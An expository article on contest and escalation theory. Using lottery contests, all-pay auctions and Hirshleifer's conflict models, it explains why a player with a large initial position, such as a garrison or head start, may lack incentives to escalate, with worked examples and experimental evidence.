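# Diminishing returns in escalation games: why a large initial position can remove incentives to escalate further

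## Contests, escalation and what a large initial position can mean

An escalation game models a conflict in which each side can keep adding resources it will never get back, such as troops, weapons or money, to try to win something the other side also wants. Economists and political scientists use these games to study wars, arms races, lawsuits, lobbying and competition in research. In many of them, a player that already has much of what it needs to win gains little by adding more, so it stops. In others, the same player keeps adding resources, or its strength provokes a harder fight.

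Suppose two states, A and B, both claim a province, and A is stronger. Each additional brigade A sends improves its chances of taking the province but uses money it could have spent at home. A should stop when the next brigade would cost more than it adds to A's expected gain. That point depends on how force affects the chances of success, how B responds, and why A is stronger.

### The rules of a contest

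A contest is a game in which players spend resources they cannot recover to win a prize or a share of it. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* defines a contest by its players, the investments open to them, the prize, the cost of investing, and a contest success function, which turns the players' investments into chances of winning. Suppose that the province is worth V = 100 to each state and that one brigade costs 1.

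In a lottery contest, a player's chance of winning equals its share of total investment. If A sends 30 brigades and B sends 10, A wins with a chance of 30 in 40, or 75 percent. *Questions and notes on rent seeking* (2010) illustrates this with two ticket buyers, Alan and Bob, where every ticket Bob buys changes the value of Alan's tickets. The 75 percent can also be a share of the prize, in which case A gets three quarters of the province for certain. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, point out that a player who cares only about average outcomes has no reason to prefer the chance or the certain share.

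In an all-pay auction, the highest bid wins for certain, however small its lead, and every bidder pays its bid. A's 30 brigades would beat B's 10 every time, but if B sent 31, A would lose the province and still bear the cost of 30. Münster (2006), in *Contests with Investment*, also calls this a "perfectly discriminating contest".

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In the lottery contest, B's ten brigades against thirty is not an equilibrium if B can afford more. An eleventh brigade would raise B's chance of winning from 25 percent to almost 27, a gain worth about 1.8 for a cost of 1.

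In the simplest of these models, both sides choose their investments once, at the same time. Escalation means adding investment to a contest already under way or already prepared for. Both decisions depend on the return on the next unit of investment. A player has a reason to escalate if it would gain by adding a unit, and otherwise has a reason to stay where it is.

### What the next brigade earns

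Let A invest x and B invest y, so that total investment is Y = x + y and A's share of the total is s = x/Y. In a lottery contest A's expected prize is V·x/(x + y). Differentiating with respect to x gives the marginal return, the extra expected prize that one more unit buys:

V·y/(x + y)² = V(1 − s)/Y

The two sides of the equation are equal because B's investment, y, is the remaining (1 − s) of the total. A has invested sY for an expected prize of sV, so the average return on A's existing investment is V/Y. The next unit therefore earns (1 − s) times the average, or a tenth of it when A's share is 0.9. A new brigade can raise A's chance of winning only by lowering B's, which is already small when A's share is large.

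With B's force fixed at ten brigades, the figures run as follows.

| A's brigades | A's chance of winning | Average return per brigade | Return on the next brigade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 75% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 90 | 90% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A player should therefore invest only while the marginal return exceeds the cost. Against ten brigades, A stops at 22, with a chance of winning of about 69 percent. It could go on to 90 brigades and a 90 percent chance, but the extra 68 brigades would add only 21 percentage points, worth 21. A player may stop while it is still far from safe and has plenty of money left, because any further improvement would cost more than it is worth.

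The share at which A stops depends on how much the province is worth. If it were worth 10,000 instead of 100, A would keep adding brigades against the same ten until it had about 306, a share of 97 percent. At a high share, another brigade adds much less than the earlier ones did, but it can still be worth more than it costs if the stakes are large enough.

Past spending does not enter the rule. A's 22 brigades matter because they can still fight, but the money that paid for them is gone whatever A does next. B's marginal return is V·s/Y. When A's share is 0.9, B's next brigade returns nine times as much as A's, so B can have a strong reason to add brigades even when A has none.

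### When both sides choose

Under Corchón's formula for the lottery contest, two players who both value the prize at V each invest V/4 when a unit costs 1. With the province worth 100, A and B each send 25 brigades, and each wins half the time. Another brigade would earn 100 × 0.5/50 = 1, which equals its cost, so neither state adds one. Together they spend half the province's value on brigades, and each has an expected gain of 25. An even split without arming would have given each of them 50. Hirshleifer (1989) showed in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* that this outcome can't be sustained under this rule, because even the smallest force takes everything from an unarmed rival, so each side would arm.

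Twenty-five brigades is also the most either state would want to send, whatever the other does. In the lecture *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a nation's best reply grows with its rival's force until the rival invests a quarter of the prize's value. Beyond that point, the best reply shrinks, reaching zero once the rival's force costs as much as the prize is worth. The lecture also covers a nation that can't afford to invest a quarter of the prize's value. If B can afford only ten brigades, it sends all ten, and A's best reply is the 22 worked out above.

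Now suppose the province matters more to A than to B. If side 1 values the prize at v1 and side 2 values it at v2, side 1 invests v1²v2/(v1 + v2)² and side 2 invests v1v2²/(v1 + v2)². With values of 200 for A and 100 for B, A sends about 44 brigades, B sends about 22, and A wins two times in three. A sends well over 25 even though this gives it twice B's force, because each percentage point of probability is worth twice as much to it as before. Nti (1999), in *Rent-Seeking with Asymmetric Valuations*, found the same pattern over a range of success functions. A higher valuation for the favourite raises its effort and lowers the underdog's, while a higher valuation for the underdog makes both sides invest more. A player who is ahead because it values the prize more therefore does not ease off, and it may even prefer the contest to a free even chance at the prize. Corchón calculates that it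 does so once it values the prize at more than about 2.4 times what its rival does.

Better troops have a different effect. If the values are again equal at 100 but each of A's brigades counts for as much as nine of B's, then by the formula in *Contest Models of War* each state invests 9 instead of 25, and A wins nine times in ten. Here both states invest less in the lopsided contest than in the even one, and they cut back by the same amount.

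### Where the models came from

The mathematics of war is older than the theory of contests. *An Introduction to Contests*, a textbook chapter, dates the first mathematical model of two armies at war to 1915 and 1916, when the Russian general Mikhail Osipov and the engineer Frederick Lanchester each related an army's losses to the strength of its enemy. They described how a battle unfolds between armies of a given size. Economists asked much later how large an army a state would choose to raise, and they came to that question through their work on monopolies.

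Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that economists had underestimated the harm monopolies do because they ignored what firms spend to obtain a monopoly. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits in securing the telephone patent. Economists now call such spending rent-seeking. Anne Krueger used the term in a 1974 study of trade policy to describe domestic producers' efforts to secure protection from foreign competition. In 1980 Tullock introduced the contest success function that most later work uses.

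Martin Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971) describes an auction of a dollar bill in which the runner-up must pay as well as the winner. Shubik called it "a paradigm for escalation", in a passage that Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes. Unlike Tullock's players, Shubik's bidders take turns and can respond to each other.

Hirshleifer then applied Tullock's formula to military combat, elections, strikes, lawsuits and quarrels between siblings. In its general form, the ratio of the two sides' chances of winning equals the ratio of their investments raised to a power m, which measures how decisive the contest is. When m equals 1, the formula gives the lottery contest. As m grows without limit, the contest approaches the all-pay auction.

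Theorists can derive these rules from axioms or from assumptions about luck in battle, but the empirical evidence for them is thin. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2007 that they knew of no empirical estimates of how arms translate into victory. The brigade counts above indicate the direction of an incentive and are not predictions about any real army.

### Five ways of being ahead

A player's initial position is what it has before choosing how much to invest. A large initial position can mean any of five things, all of which A and B can illustrate.

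- *Force already in place.* A has 60 brigades in the province before the dispute begins, and they will fight at no further cost. Against ten brigades from B, the first brigade that A adds earns only about 0.2.
- *Greater wealth.* A has no more troops in the province than B has, but it has ten times the income with which to pay for new ones. B may still devote more of its income to the fight, a tendency that Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, in *The Paradox of Power*, put down to the poorer side's stronger motive to fight.
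- *A larger share of the disputed good.* A already governs 80 percent of the province. A war could win it the last fifth at most, and could lose it the rest.
- *A large opening bid.* A sends 60 brigades before B has moved, in full view and at full cost. It hopes that B will decide an answer is not worth the money.
- *A lead in a race.* The province goes to the first state to win three battles, and A has won two. It need not relax: in a model by the economist Rasmusen, the leader exerts more effort than the follower.

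In practice, these advantages often occur together. A state that governs most of a province usually keeps troops there, and a rich state can afford a large first move. These advantages still need to be analyzed separately because they affect different parts of the stopping rule.

Force already in place raises both A's share and the total force at no further cost, so the marginal return on sending more drops. Wealth does not change that return. In the simple lottery contest, two states that can both afford 25 brigades send 25 each, even if one is a hundred times richer. Evidence that rich states seldom outspend poor rivals would therefore not help determine whether a garrison discourages reinforcement.

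A larger share of the province leaves A with less to win and more to lose, which gives it a reason to avoid war and also a reason to arm against one. An opening bid works, if it works at all, by changing B's calculation. The same 60 brigades are force in place if A already had them, and an opening bid if A paid for them with B's reply in mind. In a race, a lead changes what the next battle is worth to each side. *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) models a race as a sequence of all-pay auctions, with a prize for winning the whole race and possibly one for each battle, so a state one battle from victory and a state three battles from it have different stakes in the next battle.

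The models usually take the initial position as given, but Münster observes that contestants often invest in their ability to fight before the contest starts. A's garrison of 60 may make another brigade nearly worthless this year, but A may have spent heavily to build up the garrison the year before, perhaps for that very reason.

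## How force already in place lowers the return to adding more

Suppose A's garrison in the province gives it a head start of h brigades. A may add x new brigades, B sends y, and both decide at the same time. In the lottery contest A succeeds with a chance of

(h + x)/(h + x + y)

The province is still worth 100 to each state, and a new brigade still costs 1. A pays only for the new brigades, so its expected gain is 100 times this chance, minus x.

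### The three ranges

The return on a new brigade depends on the total force on each side, including brigades already in place. If A's total is a = h + x, the return on its next brigade is 100y/(a + y)², and A adds brigades until that return falls to 1. With no garrison, both states send 25. With a garrison smaller than 25, A still wants a total of 25, so it adds 25 − h. B faces the same 25 brigades, so it still sends 25. If A has 10 brigades in place, it adds 15 and wins half the time, the same chance it would have with no garrison. Each brigade in a garrison of this size replaces one new brigade, which saves A money but doesn't change its chance of winning.

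Once h passes 25, A has more force than it would have chosen to pay for, and it adds nothing. B now chooses y against a fixed force. Its next brigade earns 100h/(h + y)², which equals the cost of 1 when (h + y)² = 100h, so B invests

y = √(100h) − h

As the garrison grows, this amount shrinks until it reaches zero at h = 100. Against 100 brigades or more, even B's first brigade would bring no net gain.

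| A's head start | A adds | B invests | A's chance | A's marginal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 36 | 0 | 24 | 60% | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0 | 16 | 80% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0.00 |

In the last three rows the marginal return is √(100/h) − 1, which comes from putting B's reply into A's formula.

For a prize worth V to both sides, the boundaries between the ranges lie at V/4 and V, so whether a garrison is large or small depends on the stakes. If an oil discovery raises the province's value to 1,000, A no longer stops at 64 brigades. It adds enough to reach 250, and B also sends 250.

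A garrison above the lower boundary also protects A against surprises. For a given garrison h, the return on A's next brigade peaks at 25/h, when B's force equals the garrison. If h is above 25, that return is less than 1, so no force B could send would make another brigade worth its cost to A. This result depends on the lottery rule, and in a more decisive contest A might have to respond by adding brigades.

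### Saturation and deterrence

As the garrison in the table grows, A's share of the total force rises, which leaves less for another brigade to gain (saturation). B also sends fewer brigades (deterrence). Holding B at 25 brigades separates the two effects.

| A's head start | A's chance if B stays at 25 | A's chance after B's reply | Marginal return if B stays at 25 | Marginal return after B's reply |
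|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 59% | 60% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 72% | 80% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 80% | 100% | 0.16 | 0.00 |

Saturation alone pushes the marginal return well below cost in every row, so A would stop adding force even if B did not react. Deterrence matters more for A's safety. With 100 brigades in place, deterrence accounts for the last 20 percentage points of A's chance of winning.

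B's withdrawal lowers the return on A's next brigade only because A is ahead. If A were the weaker side, a cut in B's force would raise that return and could lead A to add more force.

The two effects also help determine whether the garrison was worth building. At h = 64, a brigade that A adds now returns 0.25. The same brigade would have returned about 0.63 if A had put it in place earlier, where B could see it, because B would have sent a slightly smaller force. Both returns are below the brigade's cost of 1, as they are for every garrison above 25. With equal stakes, then, a garrison this large does not repay its cost in a single contest. A state that has one probably inherited it, got it cheaply, built it for another purpose or expects to use it more than once.

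### More players and unequal stakes

Franke, Leininger and Wasser (2016), in *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests*, solved the lottery contest for any number of players, each with its own valuation and its own head start. Let Y be the total force on all sides, old and new. A player with valuation v and head start h invests

Y − Y²/v − h

when that figure is positive, and nothing otherwise. The first two terms give the total force the player wants, and the head start comes straight off it. For players who still invest, Franke and colleagues call head starts "perfect substitutes for own effort". With h = 64 in the two-state case, Y is 80. B invests 80 − 64 = 16, while A's figure is 80 − 64 − 64 = −48, so it adds nothing.

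Finding Y takes one more step, because it depends on who invests. Take any group of k players, let S be the sum of 1/v over its members, and let H be the head starts of everyone outside it. If exactly that group invested, the total would be

Y = [k − 1 + √((k − 1)² + 4SH)]/(2S)

The group that invests in equilibrium is the one for which this Y is largest. More rivals make A less safe but do not give it a reason to escalate. Suppose a third state, C, also values the province at 100, and A has 36 brigades in place. B and C each send about 19, which lowers A's chance from 60 percent to about 48 percent. A still adds nothing. It now stops topping up at about 22 brigades, down from 25 with one rival.

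Franke and colleagues found that head starts work badly for a contest organiser who wants as much total effort as possible. As long as two or more players still invest, any head start reduces the total, because favoured players use it in place of their own effort. The University of Michigan used a head start when it added 20 points to minority applicants' scores on a 150-point scale. Organisers can also multiply a player's effort. Small firms bidding for highway contracts in California get a 5 percent discount, which works as a multiplier.

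The difference applies to armies too. A has the same 90 percent chance of winning whether it starts with a garrison of 81 ordinary brigades or sends nine better brigades that each count for nine of B's. B sends nine brigades in both cases. A's ninth better brigade just repays its cost, but a brigade added to the garrison would earn back only 0.11 of its cost, so A adds none.

A garrison can also make the rival fight harder. Suppose B values the province at 400 and A values it at 100. With no garrison, B sends 64 brigades and A sends 16. If A already has 100 in place, it adds none, and B sends √(400 × 100) − 100 = 100. A's chance of winning rises from 20 to 50 percent, but total new investment also rises, from 80 to 100. B's best reply grows with the garrison until the garrison reaches a quarter of B's valuation. When the stakes are equal, A would send at least that much force even without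 a garrison, so a garrison can only deter. When B values the province more than A does, a moderate garrison provokes B to send more, and only a much larger one makes B cut back.

### When the highest bid wins

A head start works differently in an all-pay auction, where the larger force always wins. Suppose A has 60 brigades in place, so B can win only by sending more than 60. If B were sure to stay out, A would add nothing, but then B could take the province with 61. If B were sure to send 61, A would add two, and B would have wasted its money. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium each side randomises.

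Siegel (2011), in *Head Starts in Contests*, works out the equilibrium. With the province worth 100, A adds nothing 60 percent of the time and otherwise raises its total to a level between 60 and 100, with every level equally likely. B stays out 60 percent of the time and otherwise picks a force from the same range in the same way. Neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If B sends 80, it has an 80 percent chance of winning, so its expected gain is zero after subtracting the 80 it sent, and the same holds at every other level in that range. If A raises its total to 80, it also has an 80 percent chance of winning, but it adds only 20, so it expects to gain 60, the same as from adding nothing.

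On average, A adds 0.4 × 20 = 8 brigades and B sends 0.4 × 80 = 32, whereas each would send an average of 50 without a head start. A wins 68 percent of the time. In a lottery contest with the same garrison, A would add nothing, B would send about 17, and A would win 77 percent of the time. The garrison therefore gives A less security in the all-pay auction and leaves more fighting. A's restraint also has a different source in the auction, where A holds back just often enough that B expects to gain nothing whether it enters or stays out. Saturation plays no part, because each brigade A adds between 60 and 100 brings an expected gain exactly equal to what A gives up by sending it.

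For any head start h below 100, A's average addition is (100 − h)²/200 and B's average force is (100² − h²)/200. A head start of 20 cuts A's average addition from 50 to 32, but B's average force only from 50 to 48. A small lead in an all-pay auction therefore mostly reduces how much the leader adds, and only a large lead keeps the rival out.

Siegel extends the analysis to contests with many players and several identical prizes. Players with larger head starts win more often and spend less, and one whose head start is big enough spends nothing and is certain to win a prize. When players differ instead in how much they value the prize, the stronger players spend more. With several prizes, a player far ahead can also leave a prize for others to compete over. In one case with three players and two prizes, the two weaker players compete for the second prize at levels below the leader's head start.

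The size of the prize may depend on the player who holds the advantage. By Siegel's payoff formula, a player with a head start of h over a single rival expects to gain h, or the value of the prize if that is smaller. With 60 brigades in place, A expects 60 whether the province is worth 100 or 200, because B fights harder for a richer province. A therefore gains nothing by building roads to make the province richer. Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, studied people, including autocrats, who must fight to keep what they produce. When investment becomes more productive, they may invest less or more, depending on the form of the incumbent's advantage.

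So far each state has known what the province is worth to the other. *Favoritism in Contests* (Kirkegaard 2008) drops that assumption and lets each player know only its own valuation. Suppose that each state's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that A has 36 brigades in place. Kirkegaard's equations then imply that B stays out unless it values the province at more than 60. But a B that values it at 100 sends 68 brigades, rather than the 50 it would have sent against no garrison, because to win it must match the 36 and then outbid whatever A adds. So the garrison deters rivals who value the province less, but those who value it most send more brigades than they would have without the garrison.

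Kirkegaard also warns that a favoured contestant may work harder. That warning counts handicaps as a form of favour, and a handicap scales down the effect of everything a rival does. In the same equations, a head start alone always lowers the favoured side's bids. If A values the province at 100, it adds 32 brigades to its garrison of 36, whereas it would have sent 50 with no garrison.

### What the garrison must be like

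These results assume that an old brigade is a perfect substitute for a new one. If A has 40 old brigades and each is worth half a new one, its head start is equivalent to only 20 new brigades, and it adds five more. Existing force may have no value if it is in the wrong place or of the wrong kind.

How much existing force replaces new force also depends on the contest rule. In *Offsetting Distortion Effects of Head Starts on Incentives in Tullock Contests* (2024), two players with different head starts invest different amounts in a standard lottery contest, but the same amount when only the difference between their forces matters. One more brigade changes that difference by one whichever side sends it, so a head start discourages both sides equally.

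Critics have called the additive formula ad hoc, and until recently it had little theoretical support. Yu (2026), in *Contest success functions with(out) headstarts*, derives it from a short list of assumptions. One is that shifting effort between two contestants leaves everyone else's chances unchanged. For example, if one ally transfers a brigade to another, their enemy's chances stay the same. The proof needs at least three contestants, so it does not cover a dispute between two states, and it cannot show that real garrisons meet the assumptions.

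The garrison must also last. Suppose A and B contest the province every year for a prize worth 100. B raises its force afresh each time, while a quarter of A's brigades wear out between contests. A starts with 64 brigades and looks only at the current year.

| Year | Brigades still in place | A adds | B invests | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 0 | 16 | 80% |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 21 | 69% |
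| 3 | 36 | 0 | 24 | 60% |
| 4 | 27 | 0 | 25 | 52% |
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50% |
| 6 and after | 19 | 6 | 25 | 50% |

A spends nothing for four years while its advantage shrinks, then pays for about six brigades a year to stay level with B. Its lack of incentive to escalate in the third year is therefore temporary. If A planned ahead, it would start buying sooner and hold more, because three quarters of each brigade it buys this year will still be there next year. The faster force wears out, the less a large initial position matters. If all of it had to be replaced every year, A would send 25 new brigades each year, the same number it would send if it had started with no garrison.

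A's large force removes its own reason to escalate even when the force is hidden, but it holds B back only if B knows about it. Suppose B does not know about A's 64 brigades and sends 25, expecting to meet 25. A wins 72 percent of the time instead of 80, and another brigade would earn it only 0.32, so A still adds nothing.

Goel, Yan and Zeidel (2025) make a related point in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* about an all-pay auction with two rounds of bidding. Bids in the two rounds count equally, so the only advantage of bidding early is what it reveals to the rival. If bidder B can learn only whether bidder A's first bid reached 50, A has no reason to bid 60 in the first round.

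### Experiments and darts

Two laboratory experiments and one field study test parts of this theory, and they support deterrence better than saturation.

Otsubo (2012), in *Contests with Incumbency Advantages*, ran an all-pay auction with 256 students in Jena. Half played incumbents and half played challengers for all 60 rounds, against randomly chosen opponents. The incumbent's only advantage was that it won ties. The spending cap was 8 or 13 tokens and the prize was worth 15 or 20, which made four treatments of 64 students each. The results below cover the last 30 rounds, with the theoretical predictions in brackets.

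| Cap and prize | Incumbents' mean spending | Challengers' mean spending | Incumbents' wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 15 | 5.98 (5.67) | 2.17 (2.33) | 87% (84%) |
| 13 and 15 | 6.71 (7.00) | 4.04 (6.00) | 71% (60%) |
| 8 and 20 | 6.20 (6.25) | 2.10 (1.75) | 89% (91%) |
| 13 and 20 | 8.32 (8.50) | 3.47 (4.50) | 81% (78%) |

On average, incumbents behaved much as the theory predicts. Challengers spent clearly less than predicted under both higher caps, and slightly more than predicted with a cap of 8 and a prize of 20. With a cap of 13 and a prize of 15, they stayed out 38 percent of the time, while the theory predicted 20 percent. Individual players varied widely around these averages.

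The experiment is evidence that even a slight advantage can discourage challengers, sometimes more than it should. It does not test saturation, because brigades already in place let their owner win without spending anything, while the advantage of winning ties makes high spending more attractive. An incumbent who spends up to the cap cannot lose, and the theory predicts that incumbents will outspend challengers.

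An experiment by Goel and colleagues is closer to the garrison example. In it, 180 students in Abu Dhabi played their two-round auction for a prize of 20 dirhams. In one of four treatments, students saw their rival's exact first bid before bidding again. A student who had bid 12 against a rival's zero then had a lead worth 60 percent of the prize, which matches A's 60 brigades. If the prize is rescaled to 100, theory predicts that the leader adds 8 on average and the laggard 32.

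The fitted equations put the leader's average bid at about 37 and the laggard's at about 35. The leader adds nothing about 17 percent of the time and the laggard about 52 percent, while theory predicts 60 percent for both. Laggards facing so large a gap behaved roughly as predicted, but leaders kept spending as if their lead hardly mattered. These figures are rough because the equations explain only 1 or 2 percent of the variation in average bids, but the gap between 37 and 8 is large. Small leads had little effect on either side.

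The leaders in this experiment got their leads by bidding, which may explain part of the gap. Students who open with a high bid may tend to bid high in general, and some may have kept going because of what they had already spent. Goel and colleagues found signs of the second tendency, since the more both players had spent in the first stage, the less likely they were to stop. An experiment that assigned large head starts at random would separate these explanations from the possibility that a large lead doesn't reduce the incentive to escalate.

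Brox and Goller (2024), in *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance*, analysed 4,776 professional darts matches played between 2010 and 2020. The game has a built-in head start that falls partly at random, which let them compare weaker players who had it with weaker players who did not. Those with the head start performed better, and their stronger opponents performed no worse. The effect was larger where the gap in ability was wider. Across the whole sample, favourites performed moderately better as their superiority grew.

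None of this fits a simple model in which a head start replaces effort. But a head start for the weaker darts player makes a match closer, whereas A's garrison makes the contest more lopsided. Darts players also save very little by throwing less carefully, while a state saves money by sending one brigade fewer. The model's prediction that A will stop depends on that saving.

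## How the link between force and success changes the stopping point

Most of the results so far rest on the lottery rule, under which each new brigade adds less to the chance of success than the one before it. Under other rules, the first few brigades can be almost useless and the next few very valuable. A weak state may then gain nothing from adding one brigade but a great deal from adding fifty, so we can no longer tell whether it will escalate by looking only at the value of the next brigade.

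### When returns rise before they fall

In Hirshleifer's ratio form, if A commits C1 brigades and B commits C2, A wins with a chance of

p = C1^m/(C1^m + C2^m)

where m is the decisiveness of the contest. The return on A's next brigade is V·m·p(1 − p)/C1. When m is 1 or less, this return falls from the start. When m is greater than 1, it rises until A's chance of winning reaches (m − 1)/(2m) and falls after that. For m = 3, the turning point is a one-third chance of winning, which A reaches when its force is about 0.79 times B's. Against ten brigades, that means about eight.

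| A's brigades against B's 10 | A's chance, m = 1 | Return on the next brigade, m = 1 | A's chance, m = 3 | Return on the next brigade, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 5.1 | 6% | 4.2 |
| 8 | 44% | 3.1 | 34% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 50% | 2.5 | 50% | 7.5 |
| 22 | 69% | 1.0 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 30 | 75% | 0.6 | 96% | 0.3 |

If each brigade costs 1, A stops at about 22 brigades under either rule, but it is much more likely to win with that force when m is 3. In the more decisive contest, an extra brigade raises A's chance of winning more when the two sides are nearly equal and less when A is well ahead. In the ratio form, returns start to fall before the chance of winning reaches one half, however large m is, so a state that is ahead always faces falling returns.

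A state that is behind can't decide whether to escalate by looking only at the return from its next brigade. Suppose m is 3, A has 30 brigades and B has none. B's first brigade would earn only about 0.004, but a force of 48 would win 80 percent of the time and gain B about 32 after subtracting its cost. Where returns are still rising, B has to compare the net gains from forces of different sizes, and A can't assume it is safe because B's first brigade would earn little.

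Greater decisiveness also means that A needs a larger garrison before it can ignore what B does. With a garrison of h brigades, A's next brigade can return at most 25m/h. Under the lottery rule, A therefore has no reason to add more once it has 25 brigades. When m is 3, it needs 75. If A has only 50 and B sends 50, A's next brigade returns 1.5, so A escalates.

Without a garrison, the same formula gives 25 × m brigades for each state. At m = 3, each state would send 75 brigades for an even chance at a province worth 100, so either would do better to stay at home. Once m passes 2, no fixed pair of choices is stable, and the states randomise as they do in the all-pay auction.

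### When the gap between forces decides

Hirshleifer's alternative, the difference form, makes success depend on how many more brigades one side has than the other:

p = 1/(1 + e^(k(C2 − C1)))

The number k measures how much each brigade of lead matters. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) compares the difference and ratio forms with an example. Two fighters against one have the same chance of winning as 1,001 against 1,000 under the difference form, and as 2,000 against 1,000 under the ratio form.

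The return on another brigade is now k·p(1 − p)·V. It is highest when the two sides have equal forces, and if they value the prize equally, it is the same for both sides whatever their forces. In the lottery contest, the weaker side gains more from its next brigade.

With k = 0.1 and V = 100, another brigade brings an expected return of 2.5 when the sides are level. The return falls to the cost of 1 when p(1 − p) = 0.1. For the side in front, this happens at a lead of about 21 brigades, which gives it a chance of winning of about 0.89. Beyond that lead, A has no reason to add force. The lead is the same whether B has ten brigades or 1,000, whereas under the lottery rule 1,021 brigades against 1,000 would give A barely more than an even chance.

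However, a lead of 21 does not make B give up. Suppose A has 30 brigades and B has none. B's first brigade would earn only about 0.45, but B could send 51, take a lead of 21 itself and expect to gain 38 after costs, compared with about 5 if it sent none. Overtaking A is worthwhile for B until A has about 68 brigades, and beyond that B does better to send none. So with a garrison of 30, A has no reason to add force while B is unarmed, but A needs about 68 brigades to keep B unarmed, compared with 100 under the lottery rule.

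### Peace, submission, insurgency and war

Peace is possible in the difference form but not in the ratio form. In the ratio form, the first brigade sent against an unarmed rival makes victory certain, while in the difference form it raises the sender's chance only slightly above one half. That brigade increases the sender's expected winnings by kV/4, so neither side arms if V is 4/k or less. With k = 0.1 the limit is 40, so a province worth 100 is too valuable for peace. Hirshleifer's example has k = 0.04 and V = 100, exactly at the limit, so neither side arms and each expects 50.

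One-sided submission, in which one side arms and the other does not, is also impossible in the ratio form when both sides start from nothing. If B sent no troops, A would need only a token force, and B would then want to send troops. The garrison of 100 kept B out under the lottery rule because A already had it and saved nothing by cutting it. In the difference form, A still needs a substantial force against an unarmed rival, because its chance of winning depends on the size of the gap between the two forces. In Hirshleifer's example with k = 0.04, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. The first sends about 66 units of force and has a 93 percent chance of winning. The other sends nothing and keeps a 7 percent chance, or a 7 percent share of the prize. Hirshleifer considers this realistic because even an unopposed victor must use resources to locate and seize everything.

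Hirshleifer left open what happens when neither peace nor submission is stable. Ewerhart (2021) proved in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest* that the difference form has exactly one equilibrium for each pair of valuations, and sorted the equilibria into four types. In peace, neither side arms. In submission, only the stronger side arms. In an insurgency, the stronger side keeps a fixed force, while the weaker side usually does nothing and occasionally attacks with a larger force. In war, which Ewerhart also calls mutual raids, both sides vary their forces unpredictably.

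If k is 0.1 and A values the province at 100, Ewerhart's conditions give these outcomes as B's valuation rises.

| B's valuation | Type | A sends | B sends | A's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | Submission | 21 | 0 | 89% |
| 50 | Insurgency | 21 | 0, or 31 in 4% of cases | 87% |
| 53 | Insurgency | 25 | 0, or 35 in 24% of cases | 76% |
| Above about 55 | War | Varies | Varies | Varies |

A small change in B's motive can thus end A's stable dominance. During an insurgency, the size of A's force depends on how much B values the province, not on how much A does. If A, the dominant side, valued the province slightly more, it would not send more brigades, but B would attack less often. As B's valuation rises towards 55, A's steady force becomes harder to justify, because it is more than A needs when B doesn't attack and too little when B does. Above 55, A does better to vary its force as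 well.

Better or cheaper troops have the same effect as a higher valuation, so Ewerhart can show how technology moves a conflict from one type to another. If both sides start to value the prize more, peace can turn into war, as might happen between countries that share a river when water grows scarce. If only one side's troops improve, peace can turn into submission, and Ewerhart cites the Spanish and Portuguese conquests in the Americas. If the weaker side's weapons become cheaper, submission can give way to insurgency and then to war. Ewerhart's example is the fur trade, which made firearms affordable for Native Americans. More uncertainty about who will win lowers k and can turn war into peace.

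These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. The typology also depends on how luck is distributed. Ewerhart assumes a bell-shaped distribution, such as the normal or the logistic. If luck is instead equally likely to take any value within a fixed range, insurgency occurs only when the weaker side's valuation takes one exact value.

### When a lead weakens the other side's effort

A brigade can also affect how much the rival's next brigade achieves. Sorokin and Matros (2026) model this effect in *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests*. When the player who is investing more adds effort, the other player's effort becomes less effective under suppression and more effective under empowerment. Strong patent protection creates suppression because it keeps a rival from using the leading firm's discoveries, while weak protection creates empowerment because the rival can learn from them.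 Cycling is another example of empowerment, since the rider in front reduces air resistance for the rider behind.

The ratio form is always suppressive, and with ordinary bell-shaped luck so is the difference form when the two sides are close or far apart. To allow both cases, Sorokin and Matros give a player who invests x against y a chance of winning of

½ + (x − y)(c − b(x + y) + axy)

Here c sets the return on the first units of effort, b sets how quickly returns decline, and a sets the feedback between the players. Positive values of a mean suppression, and negative values mean empowerment. When both players invest effort x, the return on a little more effort is c − 2bx + ax², so stronger suppression raises the reward for investing more than the other player.

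Suppose the prize is worth 1, a unit of effort costs one half, and b and c both equal 1. Each player then invests 0.25 with no feedback, 0.29 at a = 1, and 0.50 at a = 2. Sorokin and Matros attribute the rise to the greater value of securing a lead. Beyond a = 2, no fixed level of effort is stable, so the players randomise. Their average effort falls, returning to 0.25 at a = 4. Under empowerment, effort is lower than with no feedback, at about 0.21 when a = −2.

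The players in these equilibria are evenly matched, so the rise in effort does not show that a player already ahead will escalate. The formula also gives the return for a player who is ahead. Suppose one player has invested 0.4 and the other 0.2. With no feedback, the leader's return on further effort is 0.20 per unit, well below the cost of 0.50. At a = 2, suppression raises that return to 0.44, which is still too low to give the leader a reason to add effort. The trailing player's return is 0.60 in both cases, so that player does have a reason to add more.

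When each player knows only its own cost, a wider spread of possible costs lowers average effort under moderate suppression and raises it under empowerment. The model is static, so "leading" means investing more at the same moment, not having started earlier.

### Which rule fits a real conflict

Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit a uniform battlefield, with full information and weapons that stay effective. He expected the difference form to fit better where the losing side has refuges, information is poor, and the victor gets tired or distracted. Jia and Skaperdas (2011), in *Technologies of Conflict*, trace the choice between the two forms to how luck works. The ratio form follows if luck multiplies the effect of a force, so that a large army can gain or lose more from it than a small one. The difference form follows if luck adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on the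 size of the army. Both derivations also require luck to follow a particular distribution.

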